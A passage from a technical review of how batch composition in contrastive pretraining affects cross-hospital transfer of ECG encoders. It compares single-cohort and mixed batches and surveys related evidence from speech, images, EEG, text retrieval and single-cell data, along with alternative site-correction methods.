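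The spread between the ten heads suggests why. Their age errors in Boston were almost identical, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 years. In Brazil, the 95% interval for the average error ran from 18.5 to 29.6 years, which implies a standard deviation between heads of about 8 years. Training on Boston labels fixes a head's output only for embeddings like those of Boston patients. If Brazilian patients' embeddings are different, a head's output for them depends largely on its random initial weights.

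The results for UK Biobank and PTB-XL also fit this explanation. The encoder was not trained on either cohort, and the differences between the methods were small and did not all favour the same one. If mixed batches had simply made the encoder bad at handling unfamiliar recordings, performance on these two cohorts should have dropped at least as much as on Brazil and Shanghai. The damage instead appeared in cohorts from the pool, which mixed batches reward the encoder for separating from one another.

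The article's abstract reports a 9–40% improvement from single-cohort batches, which matches the changes in the averages across all test cohorts. Average age error fell by 39%, from 12.00 to 7.35 years, and average AUROC for mortality rose by 9%, from 0.702 to 0.762. Nearly all of this improvement comes from Brazil and Shanghai. Over UK Biobank and PTB-XL alone, the average age error was 6.79 years with mixed batches and 6.78 with single-cohort batches.

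The Boston heads may not work on every unseen cohort. On the team's two-dimensional map of the mixed-batch embeddings, PTB-XL overlapped with Boston, which would explain why the Boston heads worked on it. Recordings from another new hospital might instead resemble Shanghai's, and their embeddings might then fall in the region where the Boston heads failed. Two unseen cohorts are too few to show how often this would happen.

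Another explanation is that Brazil and Shanghai differ more from Boston than UK Biobank and PTB-XL do. Both are primary-care cohorts with younger patients, and neither is from Europe or North America. Nashville, a seen cohort that resembles Boston in country and level of care, could have helped to distinguish the explanations, but the team did not include it in this test. Repeating the mixed-batch pretraining without CODE would have been more decisive. If the Boston heads then worked in Brazil, their earlier failure there would be due to the encoder's exposure to Brazilian ECGs in mixed batches, not to the ECGs themselves.

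If several hospitals pool their unlabelled ECGs but only one has labels for the outcome, the others are in the position of Brazil and Shanghai, where the model worked only when it was pretrained with single-cohort batches. For a hospital that buys the finished model without contributing to the pool, the study provides only weak evidence for preferring either method.

The team fine-tuned each whole encoder with Boston labels in three runs. Predictions generally improved, but the mixed-batch model still lost accuracy at outside cohorts, while the single-cohort model transferred well. That loss is understandable, because Boston labels contain no information about how a Brazilian ECG should relate to a Boston one. Labels from Brazil might have helped, as local labels did when Liu and colleagues moved a model between intensive-care units.

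### Clusters and recording devices

To find out what separated the cohorts, Khattak and colleagues made t-SNE maps and calculated the maximum mean discrepancy between groups.

| Encoder | Groups compared | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, mixed batches | Cohorts | 0.398 |
| Boston only | Cohorts | 0.089 |
| Pool, single-cohort batches | Cohorts | 0.029 |
| Pool, mixed batches | Ethnic groups within Boston | 0.007 |
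| Pool, mixed batches | Two device types within CODE | 0.873 |

The encoder pretrained on Boston alone produced only a weak gradient between cohorts, with no clear clusters. Differences between the recordings were therefore not enough to produce distinct clusters in every encoder, which supports the view that comparing cohorts within batches caused the separation.

The team seems to have calculated these values from the t-SNE maps and not from the embeddings, which makes them less informative than they look. The article describes the values for ethnicity and devices as distances "in the component space" and the value of 0.029 as clustering "in t-SNE space". A discrepancy of 0.398 therefore describes the t-SNE map more than the 256-number embedding that the head receives. The main text also does not give the σ used in the discrepancy formula, and the study reports no site probe.

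The discrepancies suggest that devices matter more than ethnicity, but patients recorded on different devices in Brazil might also differ in other ways. A further experiment dealt with this objection. The two device types differ slightly in their frequency spectra, so the team altered ECGs from each type to match the spectrum of the other, which made no visible difference to the waveforms. They then mapped the embeddings of four combinations:

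- Unaltered ECGs from devices A and B formed two clusters.
- ECGs from A, and ECGs from B altered to match A, did not separate.
- ECGs from B, and ECGs from A altered to match B, did not separate.
- When the team altered both sets, giving each the spectrum of the other device, two clusters appeared again.

The patients were the same throughout, so differences between them cannot explain why the clusters disappeared. The last combination rules out the explanation that altering an ECG blurs it until all embeddings look alike. The encoder had evidently learned to detect a spectral difference that a cardiologist would not see.

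The team did not test whether matching the spectra also improved predictions. An improvement would have linked the devices to the failure in Brazil. A calculation suggests that the failure involved more than a constant shift for each device. Suppose each device recorded half of the patients, with the same proportion of men, and the encoder only shifted the sex head's output by a fixed amount for each device. In half of all man–woman pairs, both patients would have been recorded on the same device, and the head would rank them as well as before, with an AUROC of about 0.94. Pairs from different devices would average 0.5 at worst. The overall AUROC would then be at least 0.72, but it was 0.60.

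### Repeated runs, missing comparisons and inconsistent figures

In each comparison, Khattak and colleagues trained the heads in ten runs on the same two encoders, and they report only one encoder for each type of batch. The p-values therefore show that heads on one encoder reliably beat heads on the other, but they don't test whether one pretraining method reliably beats the other. Pretraining another encoder from different random starting values would have taken about a week on the graphics card they used.

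The failures in Brazil and Shanghai are so large and so consistent across tasks that chance variation between encoders is unlikely to explain them. A second pair of encoders might easily reverse the small differences elsewhere, such as the difference of 0.010 in AUROC for sex on PTB-XL. The same is true of the 0.09-year difference for age on UK Biobank, even though single-cohort batches gave the larger error in every pair of runs (p = 0.002, the lowest possible with this test and ten pairs).

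The UK Biobank mortality result is even weaker. Only 68 of the cohort's ECGs came from people who died within five years, so a gap of 0.014 could easily be due to chance, although the article reports a p-value below 0.0001.

More importantly, the team did not test the encoder pretrained on Boston alone, with its Boston heads, in Brazil or Shanghai, although they had already pretrained it for the first part. If it had matched the encoder pretrained with single-cohort batches there, that would mean such batches prevent the harm done by pooling, not that pooling with them makes a model more general. The study shows which way of pooling is better, but not whether pooling would give a hospital with a million ECGs of its own a model that works better at other hospitals.

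The experiment also cannot show which effect of batch composition was responsible. The loss explains the pattern well, but changing the batches also changes how batch normalisation behaves, which could explain the pattern instead.

Several figures differ between the text and the main results table. For the mixed-batch encoder, the text gives an age error of 24.00 years in Brazil and 14.47 in Shanghai, while the table gives 24.23 and 14.33. For the single-cohort encoder in Brazil, the text gives an age error of 7.93 years and an AUROC of 0.927 for sex, while the table gives 7.96 and 0.935. The text's 95% interval for that age error, 7.60 to 8.26, is roughly 50 times as wide as the standard error in the table implies, so the two probably come from different analyses. Khattak and colleagues' preprint has the same inconsistencies. The table also shows the single-cohort age error for UK Biobank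 in bold, as if it were the better result. None of these errors affects the main finding, because they are tiny compared with the failures in Brazil and Shanghai.

Additional checks support the main result. A precision-recall measure designed for rare outcomes showed a similar pattern to AUROC. For five-year mortality, the performance gap between men and women did not consistently favour either encoder.

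The paper lists several limitations. The experiment tested only one contrastive method, so the result may not hold for encoders that learn by filling in hidden parts of a recording, or for models trained with labels. The cohorts differ in ethnicity, wealth, health, hospital systems and devices all at once, and the experiment could not measure how much each contributed. It also did not compare single-cohort batches with correcting device differences before pretraining. The paper notes that such corrections require a developer to know which differences matter, whereas single-cohort batches require only the name of the cohort.

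Most of the data are private, and the team cannot release the encoders. They have published a small example with precomputed embeddings for PTB-XL and part of CODE, and heads trained on Boston labels. Other researchers can use it to check how the heads perform on those embeddings, but they cannot repeat the pretraining on the full pool.

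## Single-source batches in speech, text and other signals

The ECG result comes from only one pair of encoders, so it needs support from other data. Researchers have also tried single-source batches, in which every example comes from the same source, with speech, photographs, brain recordings, text and single cells. The sources in these studies are speakers, people, datasets or laboratories instead of hospitals.

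### Speech

Tsai and colleagues tested their conditional losses on 100 hours of English speech from 251 speakers. Each positive pair was an earlier and a later part of one recording. Ordinary training drew negatives from any speaker, while the conditional versions drew them from the same speaker or the same recording. They then froze the encoder and trained linear classifiers to recognise speakers and phonemes (the sounds that distinguish one word from another).

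| Source of the negatives | Phoneme accuracy | Speaker accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Any speaker | 63.6% | 93.4% |
| Same speaker | 63.8% | 72.0% |
| Same speaker, with the speaker's identity given to the loss | 64.3% | 71.2% |
| Same recording | 64.2% | 72.3% |

Single-speaker batches removed a lot of information about the speaker without harming phoneme recognition. Recognition improved by only 0.2 points, not much more than the standard deviation of 0.12. The speaker could still be identified from the embeddings far more often than the 0.4% expected from guessing.

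The incentive to recognise the source is stronger here than in the ECG pool. With 251 equally common speakers and enough negatives, recognising the speaker could lower the loss by up to ln 251, or 5.5, compared with 1.3 for the four ECG cohorts. Removing the incentive might therefore change the embeddings less in a pool of a few hospitals than it does in speech.

Tsai and colleagues also used census data to predict whether an adult has a high income. Their baseline model already had an explicit limit on gender information. Taking negatives of the same gender as well reduced the gap between men and women in the model's predictions from 0.23 to 0.06 and raised AUROC from 0.62 to 0.68.

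### Photographs from three datasets

The ECG study did not show whether pooling cohorts, with each batch drawn from a single cohort, works better than pretraining on one cohort alone. Tsai and colleagues made that comparison with three image datasets: CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures of objects), Tiny ImageNet (slightly larger ones) and SUN397 (scenes). They pretrained the same type of network with the same batch size each time, then trained and tested a linear classifier on each dataset.

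| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | SUN397 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset only | 92.7% | 53.4% | 70.9% |
| All three, mixed batches | 91.1% | 50.4% | 68.2% |
| All three, single-source batches | 94.2% | 57.0% | 74.2% |

Pooling the datasets lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 3.0 points with mixed batches and raised it by 1.6 to 3.6 points with single-source batches. The added images helped only when the network did not have to tell the datasets apart.

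The ECG results differ in that the encoder pretrained on the pool with mixed batches did better than any single-cohort encoder when Khattak and colleagues trained heads on local labels. A likely reason is that ECGs from different hospitals are much more alike than tiny pictures of objects and photographs of scenes are, so the benefit of more data outweighed the harm from mixing.

Harder negatives could also explain the image results. The team trained and tested each classifier on the same dataset, and in that setting harder negatives should help even if dataset information does no harm.

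### Brain and heart recordings

In *Subject-Aware Contrastive Learning for Biosignals*, Cheng, Goh and colleagues (2020) treated each person as a source. A positive pair was two altered copies of the same short recording segment, and the negatives came either from any person or only from the same person.

Their first dataset contained electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, from volunteers who imagined closing their left fist, right fist or both, or moving their feet. The team pretrained on 90 people, trained a linear classifier on the same people's labels and tested it on 16 others. The second dataset had ECGs from 47 people, with 22 recordings for training the classifiers and 22 from other people for testing. The table gives accuracy for frozen encoders. For heartbeats and rhythms, this is the average of the per-class accuracies.

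| Task | Untrained encoder | Negatives from anyone | Negatives from the same person |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG: identify the person (16 people) | 55.9% | 88.6% | 68.4% |
| EEG: imagined movement, new people | 36.3% | 49.4% | 49.9% |
| ECG: identify the person (22 people) | 41.4% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
| ECG: type of heartbeat, new people | 54.9% | 66.3% | 65.1% |
| ECG: heart rhythm, new people | 37.0% | 49.4% | 46.0% |

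On the EEGs, ordinary pretraining raised identification accuracy by 33 points over an untrained encoder, and same-person negatives removed 20 of those points. Accuracy on the imagined movements hardly changed. When the team fine-tuned the whole encoder, same-person negatives did slightly better (53.9% against 52.6%).

Cheng and colleagues suggest that 90 people were enough for the models to generalise to new people. A classifier trained on labels from 90 people can learn to ignore features that vary between people but not between movements. The heads in the ECG study were trained on labels from Boston only, so they could not learn to ignore features that vary between hospitals. Single-cohort batches may therefore matter less when several hospitals supply labels. The small effect on new people also resembles the ECG results for the two unseen cohorts.

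Same-person negatives did not help with the ECGs. Accuracy on rhythms fell by 3.4 points, but this is inconclusive because the standard deviation between runs was about as large. Cheng and colleagues note that a person's characteristics were closely tied to the types of heartbeat and rhythm in this dataset. If a patient has atrial fibrillation throughout a recording, every negative from that patient shows it too, so recognising it does not lower the loss.

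The same could happen with a hospital cohort. Patients in a general hospital have different diseases, so an encoder still has to recognise most diseases to tell the patients apart. But in a cohort recruited from a heart-failure clinic, every patient has heart failure, so single-cohort batches would not reward the encoder for detecting it. Tsai and colleagues likewise warn that conditioning on a variable can reduce performance if the variable contains information the task needs.

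### Text

Search systems use text-embedding models to find documents whose embeddings are close to a query's. In pretraining, a positive pair may be a question and a passage that answers it, or a title and the text below it. The negatives are the other documents in the batch. If a batch mixes forum posts with scientific abstracts, the model can rule out the abstracts as answers to a forum question by style alone.

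Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Nomic Embed*, filled each batch from a single source to discourage such shortcuts. They trained on about 235 million pairs from 29 datasets, in batches of 16,384.

*Arctic-Embed* (Merrick, Xu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this choice matters by training six versions of a model for 20,000 steps each, changing one thing at a time. The score, nDCG@10, measures how well the first ten search results put relevant documents at the top, out of a maximum of 100.

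| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Single-source batches of 16,384 | 46.97 |
| Mixed batches of 16,384 | 43.74 |
| Single-source batches of 4,096 | 45.36 |
| Texts cut to half the length | 45.53 |
| Nomic's training data | 46.55 |
| Starting from a model already trained for search | 46.96 |

Mixing the sources lowered the score by 3.2 points, more than any other change. The version with small single-source batches beat the mixed version by 1.6 points, although the mixed version used four times as much data and computing power. On SciDocs, a test set of scientific papers, the mixed version improved faster at first but soon levelled off, and the small single-source version overtook it. Hard negatives could produce this pattern, because they help most once a model can already rule out the easy ones.

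These scores measure search quality, not transfer between hospitals. Each test searches within one collection, so the model must tell similar documents apart but has no use for identifying the collection they came from. Single-source batches train this ability to separate similar documents. The tests also do not use a prediction head trained on one source's labels, so they cannot reproduce the failure of the Boston heads in Brazil and Shanghai.

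### Harder negatives within one text source

A follow-up experiment suggests that harder negatives explain part of the gain in text. *Embedding and Clustering Your Data Can Improve Contrastive Pretraining* (Merrick, 2024) used about half a million query-passage pairs from a single source, MSMARCO. Merrick embedded the passages with an existing model and clustered them by similarity into ten groups, one of which contained many passages about prices. Merrick then filled each batch from one cluster.

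The training loss was much higher than with random batches, which confirms that the negatives were harder. The score on MSMARCO rose from 32.86 to 33.58, and the average over 15 test datasets rose from 39.23 to 39.50. Scores improved on 11 of the 15, but fell from 57.70 to 55.75 on SciFact, which tests scientific claims. Clustering by query instead of passage gave a similar gain on MSMARCO but almost none in the 15-dataset average (39.28).

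All the pairs came from one source, so the gain cannot be due to removing information about the source. The gain is much smaller than the 3.2 points in the earlier comparison, but the two experiments differ too much in scale to show what share of those points came from harder negatives. Merrick also mentions informal results in which splitting more than 100 million passages into hundreds of clusters raised the score from about 47 to about 48.

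Merrick offers a geometric explanation. If a query is close to its correct passage, and that passage is close to the others in its cluster, then the query cannot be very far from those others, so they make hard negatives. Suppose the query and its correct passage have a cosine similarity of 0.8, an angle of 37°. If another passage also has a similarity of 0.8 to the correct one, its angle to the query is at most 74°, so its similarity to the query is at least 0.28. If the two passages have a similarity of only 0.4, this lower bound falls to −0.23, which is almost useless.

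The real clusters were loose. The average similarity between passages was 0.26 to 0.49 within the clusters and 0.31 in the whole dataset, so two of the ten clusters were no tighter than a random sample. Merrick concludes that the argument may hold for some negatives but not all, and acknowledges that it is not a full explanation.

Harder negatives probably explain less of the improvement in the ECG study, where results in Boston hardly changed.

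### Single cells from different laboratories

Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes in a single cell. When they combine datasets, cells of the same type often look different because the laboratories used different equipment or procedures. Combining data from different hospitals poses a similar problem, and the aim is also similar, since cells of the same type should have similar embeddings wherever they were measured.

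Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a contrastive method for single-cell data in *Revealing a coherent cell state landscape across single cell datasets with CONCORD*. A positive pair is two copies of one cell's measurements, each with a random selection of genes hidden. By default, 95% of the cells in a batch come from one dataset and 5% from others.

The team's explanation depends on the order of the batches as well as the loss. If the encoder learns a signal found in only one dataset, later batches from other datasets overwrite it, while patterns of gene activity shared by all the datasets persist.

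In a simulation with five cell types and artificial differences between datasets, CONCORD identified all five types, whereas ordinary mixed batches left pronounced differences between the datasets. CONCORD's network by default rescales its internal values separately for each cell, so the effect does not require batch normalisation, which uses averages over the whole batch. This makes the loss a more plausible explanation for the ECG result too, although batch normalisation may still have contributed there.

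Zhu and colleagues also combined nearly 400,000 embryonic cells from two species of worm and counted the cells from each species in small neighbourhoods of the embeddings. With CONCORD, the proportions were close to those expected if the species were well mixed, whereas one of the other methods they tested produced neighbourhoods containing a single species. CONCORD also kept the fine distinctions between developing cell types, so it had not mixed the species simply by discarding information.

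As in the ECG study, no positive pair spans two sources, so the result supports the idea that shared parameters can align the sources. It supports single-source batches only indirectly, because the worm experiment compared CONCORD with other methods, not with a version of CONCORD that used mixed batches.

CONCORD also has a separate setting for hard negatives, which by default draws 30% of each batch from cells similar to a randomly chosen one. In a simulated hierarchy of tissues, cell types and subtypes, this helped the encoder distinguish the subtypes, but above 60% the encoder began to lose the differences between tissues. A similar design for ECGs could vary the difficulty of the negatives and the mixture of cohorts independently.

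According to its documentation, CONCORD assumes only that the datasets share some biological patterns. Zhu and colleagues expect it to be less effective when the measuring technique distorts those patterns, such as when one dataset measures whole cells and another only their nuclei. For ECGs, the nearest equivalent is a pool that mixes 12-lead and single-lead recordings.

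## Methods that keep mixed batches but treat hospitals differently

Single-cohort batches remove every comparison between hospitals, including any that might be useful. Other methods keep several hospitals in each batch and change the loss or the sampling. They give more weight to negatives from the same hospital, form positive pairs across hospitals, penalise embeddings from which the hospital can be predicted, or fix each hospital's share of the batch.

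### Giving more weight to negatives from the same hospital

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Unsupervised Domain Generalization*, calculate the loss separately for each source of negatives and then combine the results:

ℓ = −ln Σ_d w_d P_d

Here P_d is the probability that the model picks the correct partner when all the negatives come from source d. A small separate network estimates w_d, the probability that the image comes from source d. If the network gives an image a 90% chance of being a painting and a 10% chance of being a sketch, P for paintings has nine times the weight of P for sketches. If the network is always certain and correct, the loss is ordinary InfoNCE with negatives only from the image's own source.

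The team pretrained on paintings, photographs and sketches, then tested on clip art, infographics and quick drawings. With all the training labels, average accuracy was 46.2%, against 42.3% for SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. With 1% of the labels, it was 13.9%, slightly below SimCLR's 14.7%. On PACS, a second picture dataset, the difference from SimCLR ranged from −1.5 to +1.1 points.

The method also adjusts its stored negatives during training to make them harder, so the weighting may not account for all of the gain. However, AdCo, an earlier method that adjusts its negatives but ignores their source, reached only 38.6% with all the labels, which suggests that considering the source helped.

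Lewis and colleagues change the temperature instead. For recording i and negative j, they use

τᵢⱼ = max(τ_α + τ_β(1/N − wᵢⱼ), τ_min)

- τ_α is the ordinary temperature, and τ_β sets how far the temperature can move from it.
- N is the number of sources.
- wᵢⱼ is the estimated probability that i and j come from the same source.
- τ_min stops the temperature from reaching zero or becoming negative.

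Suppose there are two sources, τ_α is 0.125, τ_β is 0.1 and the similarity between i and j is 0.5. If w is 0.9, the temperature is 0.085 and the negative adds 359 to the sum in the loss. If w is 0.1, the temperature is 0.165 and the negative adds 21. A negative that probably comes from the same source therefore counts 17 times as much as one that probably doesn't.

A linear classifier, retrained on the current embeddings in every epoch, estimates w. As the embeddings lose information about the source, w approaches 1/N, all the temperatures return to τ_α and the loss becomes ordinary InfoNCE, so comparisons between sources regain their weight. The weighted-negatives version of the method treats the source of i as known and estimates only that of j, while the weighted-pairs version estimates both.

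### A test on coloured digits

Lewis and colleagues tested the method only on a toy dataset of handwritten 3s and 5s, in which colour represents the hospital. They pretrained on red and blue digits, chose settings using purple ones and tested on green ones. The shade varied within each colour group. They then trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 5s, using 1%, 10% or all of the 6,930 training labels. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. The last column shows how well a site probe distinguished red from blue; guessing would score 0.5.

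| Pretraining | Green, 1% of labels | Green, 10% | Green, 100% | Red and blue, 1% | Site probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive | 0.784 | 0.774 | 0.716 | 0.880 | 0.688 |
| Same-colour negatives only | 0.728 | 0.856 | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.496 |
| Discrepancy penalty | 0.688 | 0.908 | 0.826 | 0.865 | 0.577 |
| Adversarial | 0.700 | 0.752 | 0.764 | 0.846 | 0.543 |
| Weighted negatives | 0.807 | 0.899 | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.530 |
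| Weighted pairs | 0.819 | 0.903 | 0.871 | 0.945 | 0.520 |
| Ordinary, with random colour changes | 0.978 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.976 | 0.490 |

With 1% of the labels, training with same-colour negatives, the closest equivalent of single-cohort batches, did worse on green digits than ordinary training, but it did much better with 10% or 100%. Ordinary training got worse on green as labels were added, although its accuracy on red and blue rose from 0.880 to 0.937. The extra labels probably let the classifier fit details of red and blue digits that do not carry over to green.

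The result at 1% is harder to explain. Even at 1%, same-colour negatives did slightly better than ordinary training on red and blue digits, so the embeddings separated the two digits. Chance may partly explain the result, because each classifier had only 69 labels and the tables don't include standard deviations. If the batches were still mixed, keeping only same-colour negatives would also have halved the number of negatives, which does not happen when a whole batch comes from one cohort.

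The weighted methods depended on the variety of colours within each group. When all red digits were one shade and all blue digits another, accuracy was about 0.97 on those colours but close to 0.5 on green. In one version, the probe could not distinguish red from blue (0.502), yet accuracy on green was 0.467, so an encoder whose features do not distinguish its training hospitals can still fail at a new one.

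Choosing the settings was also difficult, because purple is a mixture of red and blue, and success on purple is weak evidence of success on green. For weighted pairs, the chosen settings scored 0.948 on purple and 0.819 on green, while another combination scored 0.914 and 0.881. Developers of hospital models have the same problem, because the hospitals available for choosing settings may not resemble the one where the model will be used. The search also covered 40 combinations of settings for the weighted methods, against 10 for ordinary training and same-colour negatives, which may have given the weighted methods an advantage.

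Lewis and colleagues computed the loss directly on the encoder's output. In preliminary tests of ordinary contrastive learning, adding the usual small extra network lowered accuracy on both old and new colours. The larger the extra network's output, the easier it was to detect colour in the encoder's output. They suggest that the extra network learns to ignore colour, so the encoder does not have to, and that developers lose this benefit when they discard the extra network. They warn that the finding may not hold for real data.

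Random colour changes worked best by far, but only because the team knew that colour was the difference. For ECGs, the equivalent would be to give one copy of a recording the frequency spectrum of another device.

### Positive pairs across hospitals

Changing the negatives reduces the reward for recognising the hospital, but does not directly bring the representations of similar patients from different hospitals together. Positive pairs that span hospitals do this, but it is difficult to decide which patients should match.

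Hasan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *M2LG-DG*, use the diagnosis. Their model distinguishes people with depression from healthy volunteers using brain scans, age, sex and years of education. For each person i, the positives P(i) are everyone in the batch with the same diagnosis from a different site. The loss is

ℓ(i) = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{j∈P(i)} ln [ exp(zᵢ·zⱼ/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(zᵢ·zₖ/τ) ]

where |P(i)| is the number of positives. People with the same diagnosis from the same site are not positives, since their scans may be alike only because they share a scanner. They remain in the lower sum, however, so the loss pushes them apart slightly.

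The team used data from 2,269 people at 22 Chinese sites and held out each of four sites in turn. The average AUROC at the held-out sites was 0.695 with this loss and 0.678 without it. This does not show whether the positives had to come from different sites, because the team did not test same-diagnosis pairs chosen regardless of site. With 21 training sites of equal size, only about one in 21 same-diagnosis pairs would come from the same site, so excluding those pairs would change little. The real sites were unequal (the largest held-out site had 533 people), so the effect could have been larger.

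The full model also had the highest AUROC at two held-out sites in an autism dataset, but the team did not test the contrastive loss separately there. The method needs diagnoses from several hospitals, so it cannot replace pretraining on unlabelled recordings.

*Feature Stylization and Domain-aware Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2021) also uses labels to form positives across sources, but drops the negatives from other sources. Dropping them removes the reward for recognising the source, and the positives still bring matching items together.

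Rescanning the same specimen provides positives without a diagnosis. Carloni and colleagues add a loss for pathology slides that has two parts:

(1 − α) d(m₁, m₂)² + α max(0, r − d(m₁, n₁))²

Here m₁ and m₂ are embeddings of one specimen from two scanners, n₁ is a different specimen from the first scanner, and d is one minus the cosine similarity. The first part pulls the two scans of one specimen together. The second pushes different specimens from one scanner apart until their distance reaches r, and α balances the two. For ECGs, such pairs could come from patients recorded at two hospitals, if the hospitals can link their records.

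Without labels or rescans, an algorithm has to estimate which images match. *Promoting Semantic Connectivity* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pairs each picture with a similar one from another source, such as a photograph of a dog with a drawing of a dog. To reduce mistakes, its main rule accepts a match only if the picture's nearest neighbour in its own source has the same closest match. The table gives accuracy on PACS with 5% of the labels. All rows use the same strong image alterations.

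| Added positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 44.3% |
| Nearest neighbour from the same source | 48.8% |
| Nearest neighbour from another source | 51.6% |
| Checked neighbour from another source | 54.7% |
| Same category from another source, using true labels | 60.4% |

Pairs across sources clearly helped, even though only about 74% of the checked matches showed the same kind of object by the end of training. Wrong matches could matter more in medicine. Two ECGs may be neighbours because the patients have the same age and sex, even though only one of the patients has a weak heart. Treating them as a positive pair would train the encoder to ignore the disease. If one hospital has no patients with a disease, every match from that hospital for a patient with the disease would be wrong.

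### Adversarial training with gradient reversal

Adversarial training makes the encoder compete with a classifier that tries to identify the hospital. At each step, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how each parameter affects the loss. A gradient reversal layer sits between the encoder and the classifier. It passes the embedding forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the way back. The classifier therefore learns to recognise the hospital, while the encoder changes to make this harder:

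θ ← θ − η(∂L_task/∂θ − λ ∂L_site/∂θ)

θ denotes the encoder's parameters, η the step size, λ the penalty strength, L_task the main loss and L_site the classifier's loss. *ClinRAG-GRAPH* (2026) applies this method to breast MRI scans from several centres, with a small weight of 0.05 on the hospital term. *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models* (2025) freezes the encoder and trains a small network on top of it in the same way, which suits a hospital that cannot retrain the encoder.

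Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, combine gradient reversal with a second penalty for health records:

R = Σ ‖w_e − w_e′‖²

Here w_e and w_e′ are the weights of the best linear prediction heads for two hospitals. The penalty is zero when the same head is best at every hospital. It targets the failure in the ECG study, where a head trained in Boston did not work in Brazil or Shanghai. However, calculating the penalty requires outcome labels from every training hospital.

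The models were trained on three hospital systems and tested on a fourth, predicting death, readmission and sudden deterioration. AUROC at the fourth system was 0.819 with ordinary supervised training, 0.834 with gradient reversal alone, 0.831 with the second penalty alone and 0.842 with both. The accuracy of a probe trained to identify the site fell from 72.1% to 39.7%. Performance at the training hospitals hardly changed (0.865 against 0.867).

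These results are encouraging, but they come from only one held-out hospital. The paper also gives no error bars and does not name the hospitals. The method assumes that hospital practice affects the records but not the outcome. This assumption is doubtful for readmission and death, which depend partly on treatment.

Other results are less favourable. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on green digits with 1% and 10% of the labels, and Bouaziz and Chebouba found no clear benefit on chest X-rays.

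Removing hospital information can also destroy medical information. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) tested this on a frozen brain-MRI encoder by deleting the directions in its features that identified the scanning site. The researchers then had a model outline brain structures in scans from new sites and scored the outlines by their overlap with the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. Deleting the site directions from the last of the encoder's five stages made no difference, but deleting them from all five lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.18. Deleting the same number of random directions lowered it only to 0.83, so the site directions must also have carried anatomical information.

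### Penalties on differences between embeddings

A discrepancy penalty needs no classifier. It adds a measure of the distance between two hospitals' embeddings, usually the maximum mean discrepancy, to the main loss:

L = L_contrastive + λ MMD²

On the coloured digits, this gave the best green accuracy of the practical methods with 10% of the labels and the worst with 1%.

In *Contrastive Domain Adaptation*, Thota and Leontidis (2021) combined the penalty with a separate contrastive loss for each of two sources, so each image's negatives came only from its own source. They pretrained on both sources, trained a classifier on labels from the first and tested it on the second. With two altered copies of each image, the penalty raised average accuracy across three pairs of digit datasets from 71.7% to 76.2%, but with four copies it lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 73.5%. Because pretraining included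 unlabelled images from the test source, the experiment provides little evidence about unseen hospitals.

The penalty could in principle help align cohorts that single-cohort batches never compare, but it can be zero even when similar patients from different cohorts have different embeddings, as in the earlier example of age groups on a circle. The penalty can also remove real differences between cohorts. Boston's patients are older on average than CODE's, so embeddings that represent age correctly should differ between the two.

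A simpler correction is to subtract each hospital's average embedding after pretraining. *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) reports that this reduced the discrepancy between hospitals' stomach-tissue slides from 35.96 to 0.54. A nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy at identifying the hospital fell from 91% to 71%, compared with 52% for always guessing the most common hospital. More elaborate corrections lowered this accuracy to 57–59% but did not improve diagnosis across hospitals, so the remaining hospital information seems to have been harmless.

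### Balanced sampling

Balanced sampling fixes how many examples each hospital contributes to a training step, without changing the loss for each example. Tetteh, Viviano and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Domain Balanced Sampling Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained supervised models on two datasets at a time. At each step they drew equally from both and added the two losses. The average AUROC on an outside dataset was 0.86 with balanced sampling and 0.82 with random batches. Balanced sampling scored higher in five of the six combinations and tied to two decimal places in the other.

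The size of the gain is surprising because the two training datasets were equal in size, so a random batch of 64 would usually already contain between 24 and 40 images from each. Another change may have contributed to the gain. For example, if each dataset supplied a full batch of 64, the balanced model was trained on twice as many images per step.

In contrastive pretraining, balancing a mixed batch would slightly increase the reward for recognising the hospital, which is largest when all hospitals contribute equally.

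### Whether to compare patients across hospitals

A negative from another hospital is useful only if the encoder has to use information about the patient to rule it out. Lewis and colleagues suggest that their weighted methods did well because they kept such negatives, whereas same-colour training discarded them. The evidence for this is mixed. With all the labels, weighted negatives scored 0.908 on green digits, higher than the 0.886 for same-colour negatives, but weighted pairs scored lower, at 0.871.

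Liu, Wang and colleagues argue that negatives matter less than positives because they mainly stop all embeddings from becoming the same. When they compared methods on PACS with 5% of the labels, theirs reached 62.9%, against 39.2% for the weighted negatives of Zhang and colleagues. But the ECG experiment suggests that negatives can matter a great deal, since single-cohort batches prevented the failures in Brazil and Shanghai without changing the positive pairs.

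Khattak and colleagues compared single-cohort batches only with ordinary mixed batches, and Lewis and colleagues tested adaptive temperature only on digits. Neither study shows which method would work better across hospitals. Single-cohort batches are easier to use because they need only the name of each cohort. Adaptive temperature adds settings that a developer must choose using labelled data from another hospital, and the purple digits show that this choice can be misleading.

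A developer could also choose positive and negative pairs differently, drawing negatives from within one hospital and adding positive pairs from patients recorded at two. This would reward the encoder for aligning the two hospitals without rewarding it for telling them apart, but the hospitals would need to have enough patients in common.

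## Other routes by which batch composition acts: normalisation, gradients and losses without negatives

Filling a batch from one hospital instead of several changes which negatives it contains. It also changes the batch averages that many encoders use to rescale their internal values, and the average gradient used to update the parameters. Either of these last two effects could have contributed to the ECG result, and both can occur in pretraining methods without negatives.

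### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation keeps the values inside a network on a similar scale during training. For each feature, the training program subtracts the batch's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

y = γ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

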